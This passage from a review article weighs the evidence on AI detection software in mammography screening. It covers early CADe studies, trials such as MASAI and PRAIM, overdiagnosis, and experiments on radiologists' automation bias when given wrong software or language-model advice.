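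Of the radiologists, 107 read mammograms both with and without the software, often because they worked at several sites. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing the same radiologists removes differences in skill, but the sites and patients could still have differed. The researchers urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

| | Fenton's team (2007) | CADET II (2008) | Lehman and colleagues (2015) |
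|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to one reader with CADe | Usually one reader alone | Two readers | One reader alone |
| Design | Seven US facilities before and after adoption | The same mammograms read both ways | US readings with and without CADe, not randomised |
| Sensitivity: alternative | 80.4% | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity: with CADe | 84.0% | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| Recall rate: alternative | 10.1% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
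| Recall rate: with CADe | 13.2% | 3.9% | 8.7% |

The sensitivities are not comparable across columns because the studies counted missed cancers differently. CADET II's sensitivities are too high because some interval cancers had not yet been identified.

### Why the British and American results differ

In the American studies, single readers did no better with the software than without it. CADET II compared a single reader using the software with two readers, and the single reader apparently did as well. If CADe adds nothing, a single reader using it should do worse than two.

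Statistical uncertainty explains part of the conflict. A second reader increases the number of cancers found by only a few per cent, and CADET II did not measure the difference between its two arrangements precisely enough to rule out a loss of that size. The software may therefore have contributed less than the near-tie suggests.

The readers also worked under different conditions. CADET II's readers had four days of training, two of them spent practising on old films. They knew researchers would compare their results with those of two colleagues. The American studies recorded what happened when ordinary clinics used the software, with no check on whether readers followed the instructions. The cancers differed too. English women attend screening every three years, and CADET II found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, twice the American rate. Tumours that have had longer to grow may be easier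 for software to mark.

CADET II is therefore better evidence than the American studies of what trained readers could achieve with ImageChecker, but the American studies better reflect the use that insurers were paying for.

### Explanations for the American failure

Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of Fenton's study who had also advised ImageChecker's manufacturer, blamed false marks for the fall in accuracy. His explanation fits the early figures well. If a radiologist has to judge several marks on most mammograms, even a slight tendency to treat doubtful marks as real will produce many unnecessary recalls.

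False marks explain the later figures less well. Fenton's team later analysed 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006. Recalls at facilities that adopted CADe rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to NEJM Clinician. In Lehman's data, the recall rate was slightly lower with the software. Radiologists using the software now had few extra false alarms, but they still did not find more cancers.

Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks. Someone who has dismissed thousands of them will probably dismiss some that are right. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammography in which CADe had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. Radiologists ignoring the marks is the simplest explanation for the lack of overall benefit, but it cannot explain why the 107 radiologists did worse with the software.

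Under the instructions, marks could only add to the findings of a careful unaided reading, so following them could not have lowered sensitivity. If the fall was real, some readers must have looked at the marks first, searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, or dropped a suspicion when no mark appeared.

D'Orsi thought the order of reading was the main lesson of the 2007 study. He told Ridley that radiologists should finish their own evaluation before turning on the marks, and should not abandon a suspicion because the software had not marked it. But neither American study recorded the order in which radiologists looked at the images and the marks. Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, told Diagnostic Imaging that "nobody knows how widespread misuse is".

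Another reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite gives more direct evidence that radiologists took a missing mark as reassurance. Radiologists in that study were less likely to report a visible abnormality without calcium specks if the software had left it unmarked. Later laboratory experiments on automation bias deliberately tested for this kind of error. The evidence from everyday American practice, however, is mainly the result from 107 radiologists, and differences between their workplaces could also have produced that result.

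### The learning period

Defenders of CADe replied that Fenton's team had studied radiologists who were still getting used to the software. An executive at Hologic, which owned ImageChecker's manufacturer, told Diagnostic Imaging that the average experience was only seven months. Fenton put the average at about 18 months, which matches the 124 months of use recorded across the seven facilities. Fenton also said that leaving out the first three months did not substantively change the results, and that the effects did not fade with time.

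The objection was reasonable in 2007, and the much smaller rise in recalls in the later data suggests some of the early harm was temporary. But Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with the software and still found no improvement.

The researcher Robert Nishikawa, quoted by AuntMinnie, raised a subtler objection, that cancer detection rates can stay flat even if the software works. Suppose 100 new cancers become visible each year and 20 remain from the year before. Without the software, radiologists find 100 of these 120 and miss 20. Software that halves the misses raises the number found to 110 in its first year, leaving 10. The next year there are only 110 cancers to find, so radiologists find 100 and again miss 10. The detection rate is back where it started, although women now get their diagnoses earlier.

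This is a good reason not to rely on detection rates alone. But earlier diagnosis should eventually lead to smaller or less advanced tumours, and Fenton's larger study found no such improvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Lehman and colleagues also found no reduction in interval cancers. The rate was 0.76 per 1,000 examinations with the software and 0.62 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

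### The gap between approval and practice

The results of early CADe studies, including the manufacturer's own figures for ImageChecker's approval, had been much better than these. Many of those studies measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms, but did not test whether radiologists would act on a correct mark among thousands of false ones.

Studies in real clinics could also miss some of the software's effects. In 2001 two Texas radiologists reported finding almost 20% more cancers with CADe among 12,860 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. They used the sequential design, which cannot detect cancers missed because radiologists had become less careful in their unaided reading. Comparing whole periods or groups of patients can detect such losses but requires far more women. Fenton's team estimated that a study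 would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity well.

The American experience shows that neither good standalone performance nor a gain in a short reader study guarantees a benefit in practice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton concluded in a 2015 commentary that society should invest broadly in a medical technology only after large evaluations prove it works in the real world, and urged Congress to end the Medicare payment.

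Results from the first detection software are much weaker evidence about whether deep-learning software works. A program with far fewer false marks would give radiologists less reason to ignore it, and one that replaces a reader does not depend on a radiologist noticing its marks. But false reassurance could become a bigger problem, because the more often a program is right, the more tempting it is to treat an unmarked mammogram as normal.

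## Screening trials of deep-learning software

Researchers have tested deep-learning software in working screening programmes far more thoroughly than they had tested ImageChecker when American clinics started buying it. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, and from prospective studies in Sweden and Germany that together covered more than half a million women. Each study used the software in a different role, so its results may not hold for a programme that uses the software differently.

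### MASAI: one reader instead of two for most women

MASAI ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara. In the supported group, Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The FDA cleared a later version of Transpara in 2024 based on standalone tests.

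The trial therefore removed the second reading for most women, but it also gave the remaining radiologist help from the software. Radiologists could see the score from the start, as in concurrent reading. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists were told to turn on these marks only at the end of their own reading, as with second-reader software. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same radiologists read for both groups.

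Screening found 29% more cancers in the Transpara group than in the control group, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000). False recalls were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the Transpara group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

The true rise in detection may be smaller than 29%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with Transpara and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the remaining quarter of the women, screening must have found roughly 94 cancers with Transpara and 58 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and trusted it more, but chance could also explain the larger difference in this last group.

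MASAI does not show which part of the package helped. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and less likely to dismiss a finding when the score was high, an effect they called a "beneficial bias". But radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest 1% of scores, although they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A clinic that bought the marks without the scores, or had less confident radiologists, might get different results.

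### What the interval cancers establish

Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if it spares them a later or worse diagnosis. The main outcome of MASAI was therefore the number of interval cancers over two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the Transpara group and 1.76 in the control group. The counts were 82 and 93, and the ratio of the two rates was

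$$\frac{1.55}{1.76} = 0.88 \qquad (95\%\ \text{confidence interval } 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18)$$

The trial tested whether the new method was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20, and its upper limit was just under that. Establishing superiority would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.

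The result is therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about 32 extra cases per 100,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A screening programme that cannot hire enough second readers could reasonably accept that uncertainty, but one with plenty of radiologists has less reason to.

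A 12% difference would be statistically significant only in a trial more than five times the size of MASAI. Britain's EDITH trial should be large enough, but it is only now about to start recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

Some news coverage missed this distinction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported the 12% reduction as established, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases". An expert panel correctly described the fall as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The Transpara group also had fewer cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43, against 59 in the control group), but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in nine.

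The trial found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. But because only interval cancers count as misses, sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if those cancers would never have caused harm. If the Transpara group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

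### PRAIM: two readers, with software if they wanted it

In PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites in support of its certificates, two radiologists read every mammogram, so no human readings were removed. Each radiologist could choose whether to use Vara's software for each examination. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the software.

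The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, which let radiologists read them faster. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the image without seeing that rating. If the radiologist judged the mammogram normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their decision for 1,077 of them, and 204 turned out to have cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts. Even an optimistic estimate for the first detection software was one extra cancer for every 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same mammograms.

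The main adjusted result is 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6%, with slightly fewer recalls (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and radiologists using the software recalled more women, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each mammogram. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a zoom function at first. The control group therefore received more than its share of suspicious mammograms, which inflated the apparent cancer detection rate of unaided reading.

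To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability *e* that each examination would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − *e* and each one in the control group by *e*. If a pair of radiologists used the software for 90 of 100 mammograms tagged normal, each of those 90 would count as 0.1 of an examination and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so each set would have a total weight of 9. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the software would have little influence on the result.

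The adjustment method is sound, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it, and it corrects only for the factors in the model. The researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the software and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero expected if there were no bias. The confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so this check could have missed a sizeable bias. Vara funded the study and employed some of its authors. The researchers published their data and code, so others can test the adjustment. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding that software can raise detection, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

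### Software as one of two readers, or as a third

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study at a Stockholm hospital, tested software as an independent second reader. Two radiologists and a program from the South Korean company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's assessments. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and could see the software's findings. The separate readings allowed Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues to work out what each combination of readers would have found (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023).

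One radiologist plus the software would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Using the software instead of a second radiologist sent 21% more mammograms to discussion but led to 4% fewer recalls. The discussions kept recalls down, because radiologists recalled just 87 of the 1,898 women whom only the software had flagged. Of those 87, 19 had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were too ready to dismiss these flags, knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong.

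Because every woman had all three readings, the study cannot show whether replacing a radiologist would change the number of interval cancers. Lunit paid part of the study's costs.

Software can also serve as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women at one German screening unit. They used a version of Transpara that, according to its manufacturer, has the same algorithm as the version used in MASAI. Any mammogram that scored 10 went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

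The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the software added 10, an increase of 9.5%. Using the software also led to 861 more cases for the consensus meeting and 149 more recalls, so about 14 women without cancer had further tests for each extra cancer found. Nine of the ten added cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that lacks the usual drug targets.

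That pattern would be worrying if it held up, but the numbers are very small. In MASAI, screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with Transpara and 6 without it. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so cancers the software missed could still have been found.

| Study | What changed for the human readers | Cancers per 1,000 women, with software and without | Women recalled, with software and without |
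|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Most mammograms lost their second reading, and the remaining radiologist had help | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| PRAIM | One or both radiologists had help | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 3.7% and 3.8% (adjusted) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Software stood in for one of two radiologists, by calculation | 4.7 and 4.5 | 2.8% and 2.9% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Software joined two radiologists | 7.5 and 6.8 | 5.5% and 4.5% |

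*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a Hungarian rollout that used a simpler version of the third-reader arrangement. The software reviewed mammograms after ordinary double reading. If it flagged a woman whom both radiologists had cleared, a single radiologist took another look, without a full consensus meeting. Lehnen and colleagues put the gain in detection at 7%.

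### Using the score to choose who gets an MRI scan

A second Swedish randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used software after radiologists had read the mammograms. The researchers offered places to women whose mammograms had been judged normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They then randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). In results presented in December 2026, women who had the scan were more than five times less likely to experience "early detection failure", according to *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026).

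This is strong evidence that MRI helps women with high scores, but weaker evidence for the software, because the trial did not offer MRI to a comparison group chosen at random or by breast density. It also has little bearing on second reading, because MRI, rather than a closer look at the mammogram, found the extra cancers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy as the one area besides mammography with strong evidence from randomised trials. In colonoscopy, the software marks possible growths on live video during the examination. The doctor can immediately move the camera for a better view, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram has to recall the woman. Success in colonoscopy is therefore a poor guide to how well software would work as a second reader of stored images.

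### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms or death. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women because doctors usually cannot tell which cancers are harmless and so treat nearly all of them. Software that finds more cancers could increase overdiagnosis.

The extra cancers in PRAIM, the third-reader study and MASAI raise different concerns. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form that also accounted for much of the increase in detection with the first detection software. The rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. In the third-reader study, nearly all the extra cancers were invasive but slow-growing.

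MASAI's results are more reassuring about in situ cancers. These made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers, and the number of low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ did not rise. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel argues that MASAI's extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a harmless tumour that would have stayed small looks the same as a dangerous one caught early.

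The total number of cancers is more informative, because randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Over the screening round and the following two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the Transpara group and 355 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the Transpara group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 must be due to some mixture of cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance.

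Later screening rounds could help to separate these explanations. If the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, the control group should catch up as more of its cancers are found at the next screening. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless, the gap should persist, provided that both groups have ordinary double reading from then on. But according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. If women in the control group have it at their next round, they may receive the same unnecessary diagnoses, which would close the gap even if the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

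None of these studies has reported whether fewer women died of breast cancer. Interval cancers are a reasonable early substitute for deaths, since they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, but MASAI did not establish a reduction in them. The evidence so far supports the claim that the software saves radiologists' time without a large loss of safety.

### Other products, readers and countries

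The results come from a few products. MASAI and the third-reader study used Transpara, PRAIM used Vara's software and ScreenTrustCAD used Lunit's. MASAI used a single model of mammography machine, while PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers. A hospital that buys a different program, or even a later version of the same one, is assuming that it works about as well.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system tested in England. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the system had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough for many more cancers to appear. When the researchers ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the scores had shifted and they had to reset the cut-off. In live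 use, the old cut-off would have flagged the wrong share of women until someone noticed the shift.

The radiologists in the Swedish studies were also unusually experienced. Of the 16 in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and those in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years' experience. Such readers may be better at dismissing false flags. Less experienced readers might gain more from the software, because they miss more cancers, or might make more errors by following it. PRAIM is better evidence on this point because it included all 119 radiologists at its sites, regardless of experience.

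The results are hardest to generalize from European double reading to American single reading. MASAI compared two unaided radiologists with an arrangement in which one aided radiologist read most mammograms. It had no group with one unaided radiologist, the arrangement the software would replace in the United States. CADET II also lacked this group, and its finding that one aided reader and two unaided readers performed about equally did not carry over to American clinics. Wendie Berg, a breast imaging specialist, told Diagnostic Imaging that MASAI was "an excellent use case for AI", but described that use as replacing a human double reader in Europe.

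The third-reader study allows a rough estimate of what a single reader might gain from the software. Of the 115 cancers found in the study, an average radiologist working alone would have found 88, and one radiologist with the software would have found about 110. The gain of about 22 cancers is larger than the 10 gained when the software joined two radiologists, because a lone reader misses more.

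But recalls would have risen from 494 to 704, even with a consensus meeting to filter out the software's false alarms. American practices normally have no such meeting and already recall about 12% of women, compared with 2% in MASAI. American patients might therefore gain more from the software than European patients, but also face many more false alarms. A randomised trial comparing one American radiologist with and without the software would test this far better than another trial in a double-reading programme.

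### Evidence on leaving the radiologist out

In all four studies in the table, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so none directly tested autonomous reading. Jessie Gommers, first author on the paper reporting MASAI's final results, told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing software as the only initial reader. With Lunit's program in that role, screening would have found 246 cancers, almost as many as the 250 found with two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. Radiologists would still have discussed the 6% of mammograms that the program flagged, but they would not have read the other 94%, including those of 23 women whose cancers a radiologist caught. This use goes well beyond what Vara's certificate allows, which covers only clearly normal mammograms.

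PRAIM is more relevant to Vara's product. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. They subtracted the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal.

That subtraction is probably too small. Radiologists in the control group, who read without the software, found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that it would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, although the groups were not randomised and the counts are small. At the control group's rate, the loss in the AI group would have been about 36 cancers instead of 20.

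Even 36 is far fewer than the 204 cancers that followed safety-net alerts, so the calculation favours the software. But a programme can use the safety net and still have radiologists read every mammogram. The fair comparison is therefore between aided double reading of all mammograms and the same arrangement with the normal-tagged ones left unread. At the control group's rate, leaving them unread in a programme that screened 100,000 women would spare radiologists about 57,000 mammograms and miss about 13 cancers they would have found.

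## When radiologists follow wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In radiology, this bias can lead a reader to act on a false alarm, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked her mammogram. It can also lead a reader to miss a finding that the software did not mark. A radiologist who sees that software has rated a mammogram normal may search it less thoroughly and miss a cancer.

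### Telling bias from reasonable trust

Relying on software is often sensible. Suppose 80 of 10,000 screened women have breast cancer, and software flags the mammograms of 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. Of the 8,936 mammograms left unflagged, eight are from women with cancer. That is about one in 1,100, compared with one in 125 among all the women screened, so a radiologist has good reason to worry less about an unflagged mammogram. This reliance becomes automation bias when the radiologist gives the lack of a flag more weight than what the image shows, and passes a visible tumour as normal.

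Automation bias also differs from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever opinion comes first, including a colleague's or the radiologist's own. Loss of skill is a separate problem because it persists when the software is off.

To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to show that readers do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Agreement with wrong advice is not enough, because some readers would have made the same mistake alone. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), for example, pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a program's help. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the program, so at most 12 of the errors came from following it.

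Errors in the reference standard can also look like over-reliance. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often students followed a program's mistakes when grading X-rays. The measured rate fell from 15.6% to 7.8% after independent radiologists re-established the correct grades.

### The first experiments

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British readers examined 60 mammograms with ImageChecker's output. Thirty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the software had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on nine. Another 19 readers examined the same mammograms without the software. They recalled the patients with the nine unmarked cancers 46% of the time, compared with 21% for readers who had the software.

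The researchers added the second group afterwards, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, 81% against 90% for readers without it. That gap could be due to chance, or the readers with the software may have been less inclined to recall anyone. Even if such a tendency explains nine points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers, it leaves 16 unexplained.

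Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some readers may have stopped searching early because they saw no marks. Others may have noticed the tumour and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The readers had been trained to study the films before looking at the software's output, which should have prevented the first kind of error but not necessarily the second.

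In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared the same radiologists with and without AI advice. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI results, and the other three had made-up ones, 12 of them wrong. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the study's purpose.

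In four of the wrong results, the AI labelled an X-ray with lung cancer as normal. The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for these patients in 2.7% of unaided readings, but in 33% when they believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file. This increase is based on only 20 readings per session, so its true size is very uncertain. On eight healthy X-rays that the AI labelled abnormal, unnecessary follow-up rose from 51% to 86%.

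In another session, the radiologists believed the AI result would be deleted. Unnecessary follow-up was 80.5% instead of 86%. Misses were 26.7% instead of 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels legally safer than contradicting it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a better-known experiment from the same year, but it does not meet the test. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

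*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But no radiologist read the mammograms without advice, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. The experiment shows that the suggestions strongly influenced radiologists, especially inexperienced ones, but it does not show how many mistakes they would have avoided without advice.

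### Experiments with real software

Later researchers used real mistakes made by commercial programs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues tested a program that looks for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the program, which raised a false alarm on half of the scans.

Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in seven, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three most experienced gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. But the least experienced radiologists also found every aneurysm with the software, compared with 69% without it. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons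 even if they doubted it, which fits Bernstein's explanation.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found that wrong AI advice had a large effect on experienced readers. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's program. On 14 cancers that the program missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

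The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it. Correct software advice can usefully change where people look. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports an earlier eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas.

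In Taib's experiment, the readers' median specificity on 14 healthy mammograms rose from 21% to 39% with the software, even though it had falsely prompted all 14. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. Each prompt came with a score out of 100, and the program prompted any area that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram whose highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the software, and only two did with it.

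The software may also have made readers less willing to recall anyone. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test in which adding AI information lowered sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised specificity from 67% to 86%. If the same thing happened in Taib's experiment, part of the fall in sensitivity came from this general reluctance to recall, not from readers trusting the software when it left a cancer unmarked.

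| Experiment | Wrong advice | Correct without software | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | No mark on a mammogram with cancer | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | X-ray with cancer rated normal | 97% | 67–79% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer missed by the software | 71% | 39% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Healthy X-ray rated abnormal | 49% | 14–20% |
| Kim and colleagues | Mark on a normal artery | 62% | 44% |
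| Taib and colleagues | Prompt on a healthy mammogram | 21% | 39% |

For Kim's experiment, the table counts only ratings of "certainly normal" as correct. Readers did worse in all three experiments on missed cancers, while the results for false alarms were mixed. A false alarm directs the radiologist to a place they can examine and reject, but nothing directs them to a tumour the software missed. Many of Kim's readers also assumed the developers had made the program highly sensitive, and they worried little about what it might miss.

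### Explanations and drafted reports

Large language models can give reasons for their answers. These might help a radiologist spot a mistake, or make the mistake more convincing.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. When GPT-4 was wrong, they gave its answer about 30% of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses repeated the first choice in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong. These rates include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, but they suggest that the format of an explanation strongly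 affects how often radiologists follow wrong advice.

In an experiment by Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul, ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with advice from GPT-5 or the weaker GPT-4o. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. In one case, four of five readers accepted a suggestion of the wrong type of tumour. More expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

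Wrong advice may cause some harm that diagnostic ratings don't show. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

There is less evidence on AI-drafted reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which reviewers judged that a finding was missing in 18.5% of ratings of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. Editing the drafts could still be risky despite the similar omission rates, because a radiologist may accept an omission in a draft that they would not have made alone.

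In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists simulated AI drafts of their reports. Reporting took about a quarter less time, with no statistically significant change in serious errors, but the pilot was too small to rule out an important increase. A stronger test would omit known findings from some drafts and compare the finished reports with ones that radiologists wrote from scratch.

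### Whether the experiments exaggerate the problem

Software is wrong much less often in a clinic than in these experiments. Taib and colleagues used 28 wrong results in 60 cases. In the chest X-ray experiment in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), a third of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. Researchers do this to collect enough errors to study, so the results are little help in estimating how many patients automation bias would harm.

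Taib's figures allow a rough estimate. If software missed 10% of the 80 cancers among 10,000 screened women, it would miss eight. If readers' sensitivity on those eight fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss two or three more cancers. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than ordinary double reading. The programs and working methods differ, but AI could clearly increase detection overall even with automation bias on this scale.

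*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, similarly found that correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. At these overall rates, feedback would reduce accuracy on balance only if it were wrong almost three times as often as it was correct. But this calculation treats all errors alike, and a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan.

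Readers in experiments also know that no patient is at risk, so they may check the software less carefully than they would at work. But the radiologists in Bernstein's study often took part on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in about 7% of AI-assisted assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under time pressure.

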